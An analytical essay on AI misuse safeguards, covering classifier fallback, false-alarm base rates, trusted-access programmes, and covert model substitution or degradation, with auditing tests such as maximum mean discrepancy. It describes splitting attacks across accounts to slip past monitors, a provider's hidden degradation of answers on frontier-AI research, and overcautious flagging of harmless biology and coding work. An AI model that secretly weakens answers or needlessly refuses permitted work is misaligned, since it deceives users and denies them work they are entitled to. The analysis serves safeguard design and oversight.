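To judge requests together, a provider must store and search them. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using their defence. They present the defence as a tool for monitoring and triage, not a finished product, and warn that it could combine a user's unrelated questions into what looks like a harmful plan.

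Unlike tracking within one account, tracking across accounts lets a stranger's requests affect how the provider treats yours. In the clustering system, a language model reads excerpts from different customers' work side by side. Anyone reviewing its decisions would probably have to read those excerpts too, and a company with confidential code may not accept that.

Short summaries expose less than full transcripts, but any mistake in them can carry over into a user's later conversations. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own evaluation. The company says it keeps them for a limited time but doesn't specify how long, and its announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them.

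The Johns Hopkins team suggests more reliable identity checks, payment, and a cost for opening new accounts, among other remedies. These make it harder for one person to pose as many, but they also shut out people who cannot pay or prefer not to identify themselves. The team also mentions privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle limit each person to one account without revealing who they are.

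### Fallback for a user or a task

Currently, a single flagged message triggers Anthropic's fallback, and sticky routing keeps it in place only within the same conversation. A stateful defence would let the provider switch models for a whole task once its requests look suspicious when taken together, or for all of a user's requests on one subject. OpenAI's stricter policy for higher-risk accounts already applies per user, but it leads to refusals instead of answers from a weaker model.

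Stateful monitors tend to flag too early, and fallback suits them in one respect, because switching to a less capable model lets the work continue where a block would stop it. The 1% limit in the Johns Hopkins study applies to blocking, and a provider might accept a higher rate if the affected users still got an answer. Pooling all accounts stopped every attack in the study but blocked 22.3% of matching harmless requests, a far lower rate than Anthropic accepted in biology at Fable 5's launch.

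However, pooling stopped those attacks because the attacker never received the blocked piece, whereas under fallback the attacker gets the weaker model's version. If the piece is a short, ordinary program, Opus 4.8 can probably write it, and the attack goes ahead. Switching models for one piece therefore helps only if that piece needs the stronger model. Suppose a task has six parts and only the fourth is too hard for Opus. Switching the rest of the task to Opus would stop the attacker only if it happened before the stronger model completed the fourth part.

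Mistakes also do more harm when a switch covers more than one message. If a virologist asks 50 questions a week, a mistaken week-long switch deprives them of 50 good answers instead of one. A provider would need stronger evidence for a longer switch and should limit it to the subject that caused concern. It would also need to make new accounts harder or more expensive to open, since an attacker who can freely open another one can return to the stronger model within minutes.

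## What false alarms cost legitimate users

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, ten of which are harmful. Its classifier is very accurate: it catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged requests will be harmless.

The next table varies the false positive rate and keeps everything else the same.

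| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False positives | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

Harmful requests are so rare that even a classifier that wrongly flags only one harmless request in 100,000 is wrong about half the time it raises a flag. Less accurate classifiers are wrong more often, so a provider's policy for flagged requests mostly affects innocent users. This is the strongest argument for sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

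Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a refusal does one unit of harm to an honest user and a weaker answer does 0.2 units. With 1,000 false positives, refusal does 1,000 units of harm to honest users and fallback does 200. Fallback also answers the 9.5 malicious requests, and each of those answers would have to do about 84 units of extra harm to cancel out the 800 units that fallback avoids. An attacker who could have picked Opus from the menu anyway gains almost nothing from the fallback, so the extra harm is close to zero. But an answer that helps someone make a known biological weapon could do far more harm than refusing 84 honest users, which is a good reason to block such requests outright, as Anthropic does.

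### Fable 5's record

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The rate per request must have been lower, since a session can contain many requests. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 5% of 50-request sessions would contain at least one flagged request.

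The average also doesn't show how unevenly false alarms affected users. Someone drafting sales emails might never have seen a fallback, while a biology student would have seen one after nearly every question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though Fable 5 was answering it normally by the time the article came out. This is only one example, but it shows that the classifier could flag questions far removed from anything dangerous.

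False alarms in routine coding then rose with the classifier introduced at the June redeployment, though Anthropic gave no figure.

The biggest improvement came in August. Anthropic's biology classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to flag and what to allow. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still flagged harmful requests and dual-use research. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare professionals can get more help with clinical tasks.

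The 85% drop that Anthropic reported in August covered all biology-related fallbacks in its tests. In September, the company applied the same figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September claim leaves out professional research, where the improvement was probably much smaller.

September's 60% drop in cybersecurity interventions is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic also described it as a 60% cut in false positives, but part of it came from letting Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities, not from a more accurate classifier. Users doing routine security work should still expect "high fallback rates", according to Anthropic's help page.

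None of these figures is a false positive rate. Cutting false positives by 85% would reduce the 1,000 in the opening example to 150, which is still about 16 for every harmful request caught.

A false alarm can raise a user's bill as well as lower the quality of the answer, because a user whose biology question is flagged may pay for both the blocked request and the Opus answer. Anthropic credits the extra cost of having Opus process a conversation that Fable 5 had already stored.

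### Professional work that still falls back

Since the August update, professional biology work such as drug design still goes to Opus instead of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, which offers research labs a special plan, confirms that biologists and chemists are limited to Opus models for now.

Anthropic would not count most of these flags as false positives, because it uses the term for flags on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and drug design is within that scope. A chemist working on a cancer drug has a harmless purpose but still gets the weaker model, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would flag the chemist's requests. Published reductions in false positives can therefore leave out the users who lose the most.

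Anthropic's own results suggest that biologists lose considerably when a false alarm sends their requests to a weaker model. In blinded comparisons at the June launch, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Nearly half of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 targets worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Anthropic gave no figure for Opus on the same targets. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback in biology, so the gap may be smaller than the June comparison implies. But even modestly better ideas could save a research group months of laboratory work.

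### When the model changes during a task

An AI agent may make hundreds of requests and read many files in one job, so the job is more likely than a short chat to trigger a false alarm. For example, if each request had a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, an agent that made 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. After a flag, the weaker model usually handles the rest of the job.

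*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, though the study is mainly about how coding agents cope with restricted permissions. It tested 12 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three security settings, for a total of 801 trials per agent. The researchers left Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 on, because that is what a company would deploy, and recorded which model served every request.

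| Who did the work | Share of Fable 5's trials |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 72.4% |
| Both models | 14.7% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 12.9% |

Davidovich and colleagues found at least one fallback in 27.6% of Terminal-Bench trials, compared with 20.9% in Anthropic's system card. The stricter coding classifier from June and the restricted settings might each explain some of the difference, but they tested neither explanation. Both figures are far above the 5% of sessions Anthropic reported for ordinary use. Terminal-Bench includes tasks on code-breaking and protein design, so it probably triggers the classifiers more often than most programming work does.

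Opus 4.8 served 29.9% of all requests but took part in a smaller share of trials, so trials with a fallback must have involved more requests on average than the others. Either longer jobs gave the classifiers more to flag, or Opus needed more steps to finish.

The study also gives some of the best evidence that fallback serves honest users better than refusal. Claude Opus 5 did not fall back in these tests, and all 39 of its trials with a refusal ended at that point. Fable 5 fell back in about 221 trials, but only seven of its trials ended in a refusal. If every trial with a fallback had ended in a refusal instead, and the rest had succeeded at Fable 5's average rate of 71%, its success rate would have dropped to about 51%. This is a rough estimate, since the flagged tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

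Fallback did not help with every task. In the protein design task, Opus 4.8 took over every request and then also refused. All the Claude models in the study refused that task, so falling back to a different one would not have changed the result.

Switching models partway through a long job causes problems that don't arise in a short conversation. Suppose Fable 5 plans a large change to a company's software and completes 120 of 200 steps before a file about encryption triggers a fallback to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 must then finish the plan without the reasoning behind it. If the result has a bug, the developer needs to know which model wrote which part, and running the job again may not reproduce the switch.

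On Terminal-Bench, the loss of quality is likely to be small. With no restrictions, the agent using Fable 5 with fallback passed 79.0% of trials, and the one using Opus 4.8 passed 74.9%. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Long tasks are also the most exposed to false alarms, so users may lose the stronger model most often on the tasks where it helps most.

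### What a benchmark score describes

When fallback is on, a benchmark score for Fable 5 describes a mixture of models. With the shares that Davidovich and colleagues found, the score across all three settings is

score = 0.724 × F + 0.147 × M + 0.129 × O

F is the success rate in the trials that Fable 5 completed alone, M is the rate in the mixed trials, and O is the rate in the trials that Opus 4.8 completed alone. The overall score is not enough to calculate F. Using Opus 4.8's usual score for O would not solve this, because the classifier determined which tasks Opus received, and those tasks may be unusually hard or easy.

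Running the same underlying model with different safeguards measures the effect more cleanly. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the gap of about five points is a fair estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score on this test. Fable 5 scored 42.0%, ten points below Opus 5, although Anthropic presents Fable as the more capable class of model. Its safeguards may account for some of that gap, but Anthropic published no Mythos 5 score to show how much.

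Test scores also depend on how flagged tasks are counted. In most of Anthropic's September tests, an Opus model completed the flagged tasks. But on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Anthropic gave both Fable models a zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened. A low score there could therefore reflect a lack of skill or a cautious classifier.

A company choosing a product should use the mixed score, because it will be paying for the mixture. It should also check the score's date, because a classifier update can change the score without any change to the model. The mixed score can mislead people who are judging how dangerous a model is. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones in the same family on biology tests because providers have added safeguards that refuse risky tasks. The newer models' underlying ability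 may have risen even though their scores fell.

### Trusted access as a remedy

In principle, the right remedy for professionals is to vet them and give those who pass a model with fewer safeguards. Vetted users are less likely to send malicious requests, and professionals lose more than casual users do when a weaker model answers.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes began at different scales. OpenAI's checks users' identities and unlocks more capabilities at higher levels of verification. In April 2026 it added a top tier with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview at that point. By early June, about 200 groups had access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional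 Groups* (2026).

Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program much more widely on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) concedes that the default safeguards "block most cyber work" and invites security teams to apply for one of three tiers, each of which includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains how the tiers differ. Defense Access covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malware, and is open to individual researchers. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission, but only organisations qualify. Specialized Access includes the existing members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for defenders of critical software.

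Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter security requirements. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data, and those with Defense Access must also adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys by 15 December. These requirements make sense because a stolen account with relaxed safeguards would be very useful to a criminal, but they are a burden that ordinary customers do not face. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer monitoring in return for fewer filters.

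Vetted users still face some restrictions. Cycode, a software security company that joined the programme, says Anthropic can lift blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting vulnerabilities, but not on activities with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. OpenAI likewise bars its trusted users from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation.

Biologists have gained access more slowly. As of September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, run with the US government, and had limited Mythos 5.1 to some US organisations. The programme now offers verified life science organisations the company's most capable models for internal research. A student or independent researcher without such an organisation would have trouble qualifying.

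A freelance penetration tester is in the same position, because individuals cannot apply for the Red Team tier. Other people could qualify but cannot accept data retention, perhaps because of a promise to a client. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the wider concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose business to an equally trustworthy competitor that already has it.

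Trusted access is least useful to people who touch a sensitive subject only occasionally. A programmer whose debugging triggers the cybersecurity classifier once a month will not apply for it, and neither will someone who asks what protein is. Davidovich and colleagues ran into this problem while running a public benchmark. Their company had not enrolled in OpenAI's programme, and OpenAI's safeguards flagged 43 of the 801 trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the coding models in the study. The agent retried automatically and got through in 25, but the other 18 ended early.

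Neither company has published how its false positives divide between professionals and occasional users. If most affect occasional users, as the base rates suggest they might, a more precise classifier would help more people than a larger access programme. Professional biologists would still need the programme, because the classifier is meant to flag work like theirs.

Anthropic also offers defenders some of the benefit of Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it. Its product Claude Security uses the model to scan a company's code and suggest patches, which a person then reviews. This could suit a hospital that wants its software fixed and does not need to write exploits, but it does not replace a general assistant for a security researcher.

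### Did broad safeguards avoid a delay?

Anthropic defends Fable 5's early false alarms by arguing that more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months. This is plausible, since the August update to the biology classifier came 58 days after launch. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the work would have taken without a launch. User feedback may have sped it up, in which case the delay would have been longer than 58 days.

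The export controls took Fable 5 offline for 19 of those days, so the benefit was smaller than the dates suggest. Customers, including programmers with large projects, still had about 39 days with a better model before the August update.

As users, biologists had little to lose from the early launch, because if Anthropic had waited, they would have gone on using Opus 4.8, the same model that answered their flagged questions. They have more reason to complain about what followed. The August update helped students and patients within two months, but by early September most professional biologists still could not use the stronger model for their research. The estimate of "weeks or months" was for a better classifier, not for opening up drug design.

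The argument is weaker on safety. Misuse the classifier missed could hurt people who never used Fable 5, and each miss does more harm as the model becomes more capable. Eventually a provider may be unable to find a classifier setting that catches enough misuse and still leaves honest users with a product worth having.

Anthropic now appears less willing to make the trade it made in June. On 30 November, its chief executive announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until the company's misuse filters improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause is meant to keep safety and security measures in step with development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, still rejects halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing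 down enough to manage the risks.

The pause shows that Anthropic no longer considers wide safeguards with a fallback enough to justify releasing whatever model comes next. The June decision may still have been right, because the next models will presumably be more capable and a missed request could do more harm. The pause withholds the new model from all general users for every task, including the great majority of tasks that no classifier would have flagged, whereas false alarms deny the stronger model only to some users for some tasks.

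## Hidden switches and user trust

When Claude Fable 5 passes a biologist's question to an Opus model, the biologist sees a notice and can take the weaker answer into account. A provider could also weaken the answer without telling the user, either by having another model answer in place of the chosen one (hidden substitution) or by making the chosen model less effective (hidden degradation).

| Practice | Model that answers | What the user sees | Example |
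|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed fallback | A weaker one | A notice and the model's name | Fable 5's biology safeguard |
| Hidden substitution | A different one | An ordinary answer | ChatGPT's safety router in September 2025 |
| Hidden degradation | The chosen one, weakened | An ordinary answer | Fable 5's first safeguard against frontier AI development |

Press accounts of the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 mixed these up. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the program would default to a less capable model if a researcher used it to build AI. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* also described requests quietly going to a lesser model. That would be hidden substitution, which Anthropic's original system card ruled out: "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model."

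Anyone investigating a request may be able to detect a substitution from a log that records which model answered, but the API's `model` field would not reveal hidden degradation because it would still correctly list Fable 5.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic wrote in the system card that, unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, this one "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves it.

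It listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the request or its accompanying instructions before the model reads them. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which a provider can apply to only some requests.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This concentration implies that the safeguard would have affected a much larger share of those organisations' requests, though they could not have seen it. If they sent an average amount of traffic each, it would have weakened the responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%.

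In the system card, Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. A spokesperson later told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also had a national security reason, to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

According to the revised system card, early prototypes of the safeguard, which was meant to make Mythos 5 worse at one subject, also caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. Anthropic monitored signs of distress during development and reports that the launched version did not increase them.

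### The objections and the reversal

Critics learned of the safeguard from page 13 of a 319-page document, not by noticing bad answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert found the visible safeguards frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them. However, Lambert considered a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" to be "categorically misaligned". Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model, as it did for other subjects. The inconsistency made the safeguard look like a way to protect Anthropic's lead.

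Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Ball thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

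Other critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible does not address their concern. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. The frontier would still advance, and Anthropic's advantage would grow.

Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a misaligned Claude could cause harm. The hidden safeguard would have done something similar on purpose. A company enforcing its terms of service is different from a model acting on its own initiative, but in both cases the affected developers would get worse help and no explanation.

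Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI. It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to get right and that hiding this one had let it launch quickly, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had therefore used secrecy in place of a finished classifier, much as it used fallback itself in biology.

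Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting such requests altogether. Lambert praised its speed but thought it did not fully repair the broken trust. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing. Mowshowitz gave the reversal an A+ but the explanation a B-, because Anthropic could have taken more responsibility for the error.

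### ChatGPT's safety router

The dispute over ChatGPT in September 2025 was about hidden model switches. OpenAI had announced the general policy on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which said sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models within the next month. On 27 September, users posted evidence that ChatGPT was passing some of their messages to a model they had not chosen.

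Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decided message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder noted that these topics were broader than the "acute distress" OpenAI had given as the reason for switching earlier that month.

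In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), a user called Lex examines 48 exchanges. The technical records for some of them list "gpt-5-chat-safety" as the model that replied, which is good evidence that the switches happened. Lex also concludes that any emotional or personal language could trigger a switch. In the most striking example, a plain request to shorten a reply stayed with GPT-5, while a similar request that began with praise and used a pet name for the chatbot went to the safety model.

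That example is suggestive but not a controlled test. Lex reports only one message of each kind, and something earlier in the conversation could have caused the difference. One person also ran all the tests, with an AI model parsing the data. The analysis supports the claim that the router sometimes acted on harmless messages, but it cannot show how often this happened to ChatGPT users in general.

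OpenAI's defence of how it notified users was weaker than its defence of the policy itself. It had told the public that it would route some conversations, and users could find out which model was active by asking, but people only ask if they already suspect a switch. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the router off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch had happened. One user complained that the menu for choosing a model was now "basically UI theater".

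The lack of a notice also encouraged other theories. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a user claimed that OpenAI was rerouting ordinary messages to save resources. The claim may be wrong, but other users had no way to check it. If OpenAI had notified users of each switch and the reason for it, they could at least have disputed the reason.

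In February 2026, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made a similar complaint. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes the tool becoming slower one afternoon and giving answers with a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. Although this is only one user's log, it illustrates how hidden substitution can be easier for users to confirm than hidden degradation.

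OpenAI now handles some flagged requests more openly. According to its help page, users of certain models see a message when a cybersecurity or biology request needs extra safety checks. They can wait or choose to retry with a faster model that may be less capable, so the switch isn't hidden from them.

### Testing the argument for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that a hidden flag gives attackers no feedback, so the provider can flag fewer honest requests. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but argues that it leaves out the harm caused by suspicion. If people know that a provider may secretly weaken answers, they will doubt many answers that it has not weakened.

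Mowshowitz illustrates the problem with hypothetical figures. A hidden safeguard might affect 0.03% of requests and a visible one 0.3%, but the hidden one might make users worry about 3%. Let D be the harm to an honest user from a secretly degraded answer, V the harm from a visible fallback, and W the harm from needlessly doubting a good answer. For honest users, secrecy is better only if

0.03 × D + 3 × W < 0.3 × V

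If a hidden weak answer is as bad as a visible one, so that D equals V, secrecy is better only if W is less than 9% of V. If D is more than ten times V, secrecy is worse even if nobody worries. D could be that large because a user who doesn't know about the fallback may spend days building on a bad answer instead of checking it or trying another provider.

Secrecy might still be justified if it kept attackers from noticing the switch. In frontier AI development it probably would not do so for long, because results such as a training program's speed or a trained model's score are easy to measure. Suppose Fable normally solves 80% of a set of test problems and the weakened version solves 50%. With about 40 attempts under each condition, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the conventional 5% limit on false alarms. If the safeguard lowered the success rate only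 to 75%, the tester would need about 1,100 attempts under each.

A rival laboratory could afford either test, but a doctoral student would struggle to pay for the larger one. The provider also faces a trade-off, because more severe degradation withholds more but is easier to detect. Anthropic had publicly disclosed that the safeguard existed, so serious competitors knew to look for it. Keeping it secret would have made it harder to find but would probably have caused a worse scandal when somebody found it.

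Secrecy should last longer in biology because experiments can take weeks and fail for many reasons, so an attacker given a subtly worse protocol might not suspect the model. But an honest biologist would not suspect it either, and might waste months of work or trust a wrong safety estimate. Hidden degradation is most effective against attackers, and most harmful to honest users, when answers are hard to check.

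Secrecy is harder to justify for the ChatGPT router, because a person in distress is not usually trying to work out what triggers the classifier. OpenAI might reasonably have worried that a prominent notice would make someone in crisis feel judged, but a small label with the model's name would have been less likely to do so.

### Weak answers and hard problems

Suppose an engineer asks Fable to speed up a training program, and the suggested change does not work. Fable fails at such tasks 30% of the time normally and 60% of the time when a hidden safeguard weakens it. The engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the safeguard is active. After one failure, that probability should rise to 18%. After three independent failures in a row, it should be 47%.

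So even after three failures, the engineer is about equally likely to be facing a hidden safeguard or a hard problem. If the problem is hard, it makes sense to simplify it or give up on the idea, but if a hidden safeguard is the cause, the engineer should use another model. With a visible fallback, the engineer would know the cause after the first attempt.

Hidden degradation could also distort research results. For example, a team might use Fable to write programs for two training methods and then compare the methods. If the safeguard weakened only one of the programs, a good method could look bad. Understanding AI reports that critics worried about the same problem in benchmarks and academic AI research. When fallback is visible, researchers can record which model did the work, as Davidovich and colleagues did on Terminal-Bench, and report the affected runs separately. If the degradation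 were hidden, they would not know which runs were affected.

Mowshowitz points out, in partial defence of Anthropic, that every AI company limits its models in ways users cannot see, because training discourages some kinds of answer. But limits from training are present in every copy of the model, so a benchmark on the right subject can measure them. A safeguard that acts only on selected requests can worsen the answers a particular user needs without changing the benchmark score.

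Suspicion can also be hard to settle when the provider has hidden nothing. In 2025, Codex users complained that the tool was getting worse, and OpenAI's team investigated using records that outsiders can't see. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) found no large fault that would explain a consistent decline, and attributed the complaints to changes in behaviour over time and several smaller problems. Users without those records have little hope of working this out from a few disappointing sessions.

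### Detecting a different model from its answers

Statistical tests can detect a hidden switch more reliably than a user's impressions can. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two sets of samples. An auditor sends the same prompts several times each to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model. Because language models vary their answers, the auditor compares how often each answer appears, not whether individual answers match.

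The test uses a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k measures how similar two answers are, its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose the prompt asks for the name of a city, and k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The trusted model answers Paris 60% of the time and Rome 40%. The service answers Paris 30% of the time and Rome 70%. Two answers from the trusted model match 52% of the time, two from the service 58%, and one from each 46%. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. If both sources used the same model, MMD² would be zero apart from chance variation.

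To allow for chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the real ones. If they rarely differ that much, the two sources probably differ.

Gao and colleagues used a simple measure of similarity between strings of text. With an average of ten samples per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations, so in a typical case it would detect the change about three times in four. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Compressing a model to save memory also changes its answers, so this does not prove that the providers had swapped in another model.

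In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song examined how tests for hidden model switches fail. Tests that use only the answers' text struggled when the provider changed the model subtly, such as by compressing it, or substituted another model for only some requests. Comparing log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each token, gave stronger evidence, but many providers do not reveal them. The team also discussed secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, though this requires the provider's cooperation.

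The city example shows why partial substitution is hard to detect. If the service switches models at random for a share a of requests, the gap between the two sets of answers shrinks in proportion to a, and MMD² in proportion to a². With one request in ten switched, MMD² falls from 0.18 to 0.0018, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many samples as when every request is switched. At 0.03% of requests, the auditor would need about 11 million times as many.

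Safety classifiers switch models depending on the subject of the prompt rather than at random, so an auditor has to choose prompts from the sensitive subject. Questions about cities would never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, however many samples the audit used. Cybersecurity questions might trigger it nearly every time, and then the test could work with few samples, but they might also attract the provider's attention.

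The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Gao and colleagues had one because Meta publishes Llama's weights, but Anthropic does not publish Fable's. An auditor who suspects that Opus 4.8 is secretly answering in Fable's place can still buy answers from Opus 4.8 and check whether they match. This approach does not work for hidden degradation, because nobody sells a copy of Fable that is known to be unhindered in the restricted subject, or one that is known to be degraded. The auditor could measure how well the model performs in that subject, but would not know how well it should perform.

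### What is known about trust

Most of the evidence on how users respond to hidden switches consists of public complaints. These show that some people care a great deal, including people who usually side with Anthropic on safety, but they do not show how many users changed their behaviour. People who post about a model are unlikely to be typical of its users, and some commentators had other priorities. Goldman reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, focused on Fable 5's capabilities rather than its restrictions.

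The complaints support Mowshowitz's point that suspicion spreads beyond the affected requests. After Anthropic published its estimate of 0.03%, many people on social media insisted that the true rate was much higher. They had no data, and no one else outside Anthropic had any with which to correct them. Lambert's reaction shows that the damage can also outlast the safeguard, since doubts about Anthropic remained after the company removed it.

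A controlled experiment could test whether a notice makes people use AI more safely, which public reaction cannot settle. It could give participants an AI assistant, switch some of them to a weaker model with a notice and others without one, and count how many planted errors each group caught. The notice might lead people to check answers more carefully. It might also lead them to reject correct answers because a weaker model wrote them, or they might stop reading the notices after seeing many of them. The best design would depend on which of these responses is most common.

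### Whether the law requires a notice

Lex argues that OpenAI's router could support a claim of deceptive trade practice under the Australian Consumer Law, because users received a different product from the one they had selected. This is one writer's opinion, not a court's finding, but it is plausible because that law bans misleading conduct in trade. Consumer laws in many other countries do too.

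In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Hidden substitution fits this description better than hidden degradation. If Opus 4.8 writes an answer labeled as Fable 5's, the label is false, and a customer who paid Fable's higher price has an obvious complaint. A customer who received an answer from a weakened Fable would have to show that the company had led them to expect better, since the label would be accurate.

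Anthropic could have replied that it disclosed the hidden safeguard in its system card. That would have helped, but the disclosure was on page 13, which few customers read, and regulators do not generally accept that fine print corrects a misleading impression. Terms of service that forbid building competing models are also a weak defence, because the safeguard could have flagged customers who were not building them.

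The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services restricts changes to a continuing service beyond those needed to keep it working as agreed. A trader can make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, and the trader must tell the consumer clearly. It is uncertain whether this covers a switch that lasts for one message. A provider could argue that routing was part of the service from the start, in which case the contract would have to describe it.

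The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this duty does not include naming the model behind each answer. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. That documentation could mention that a fallback exists, but this requirement does not oblige developers to announce every switch.

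Consumer rules also leave out many of the customers with the most at stake. The digital content directive protects individuals buying for private purposes, but not a laboratory or software company using the API for its work. These customers depend mainly on their contracts, and those that need to know which model did the work and whether the provider had weakened it should ask for both in writing.
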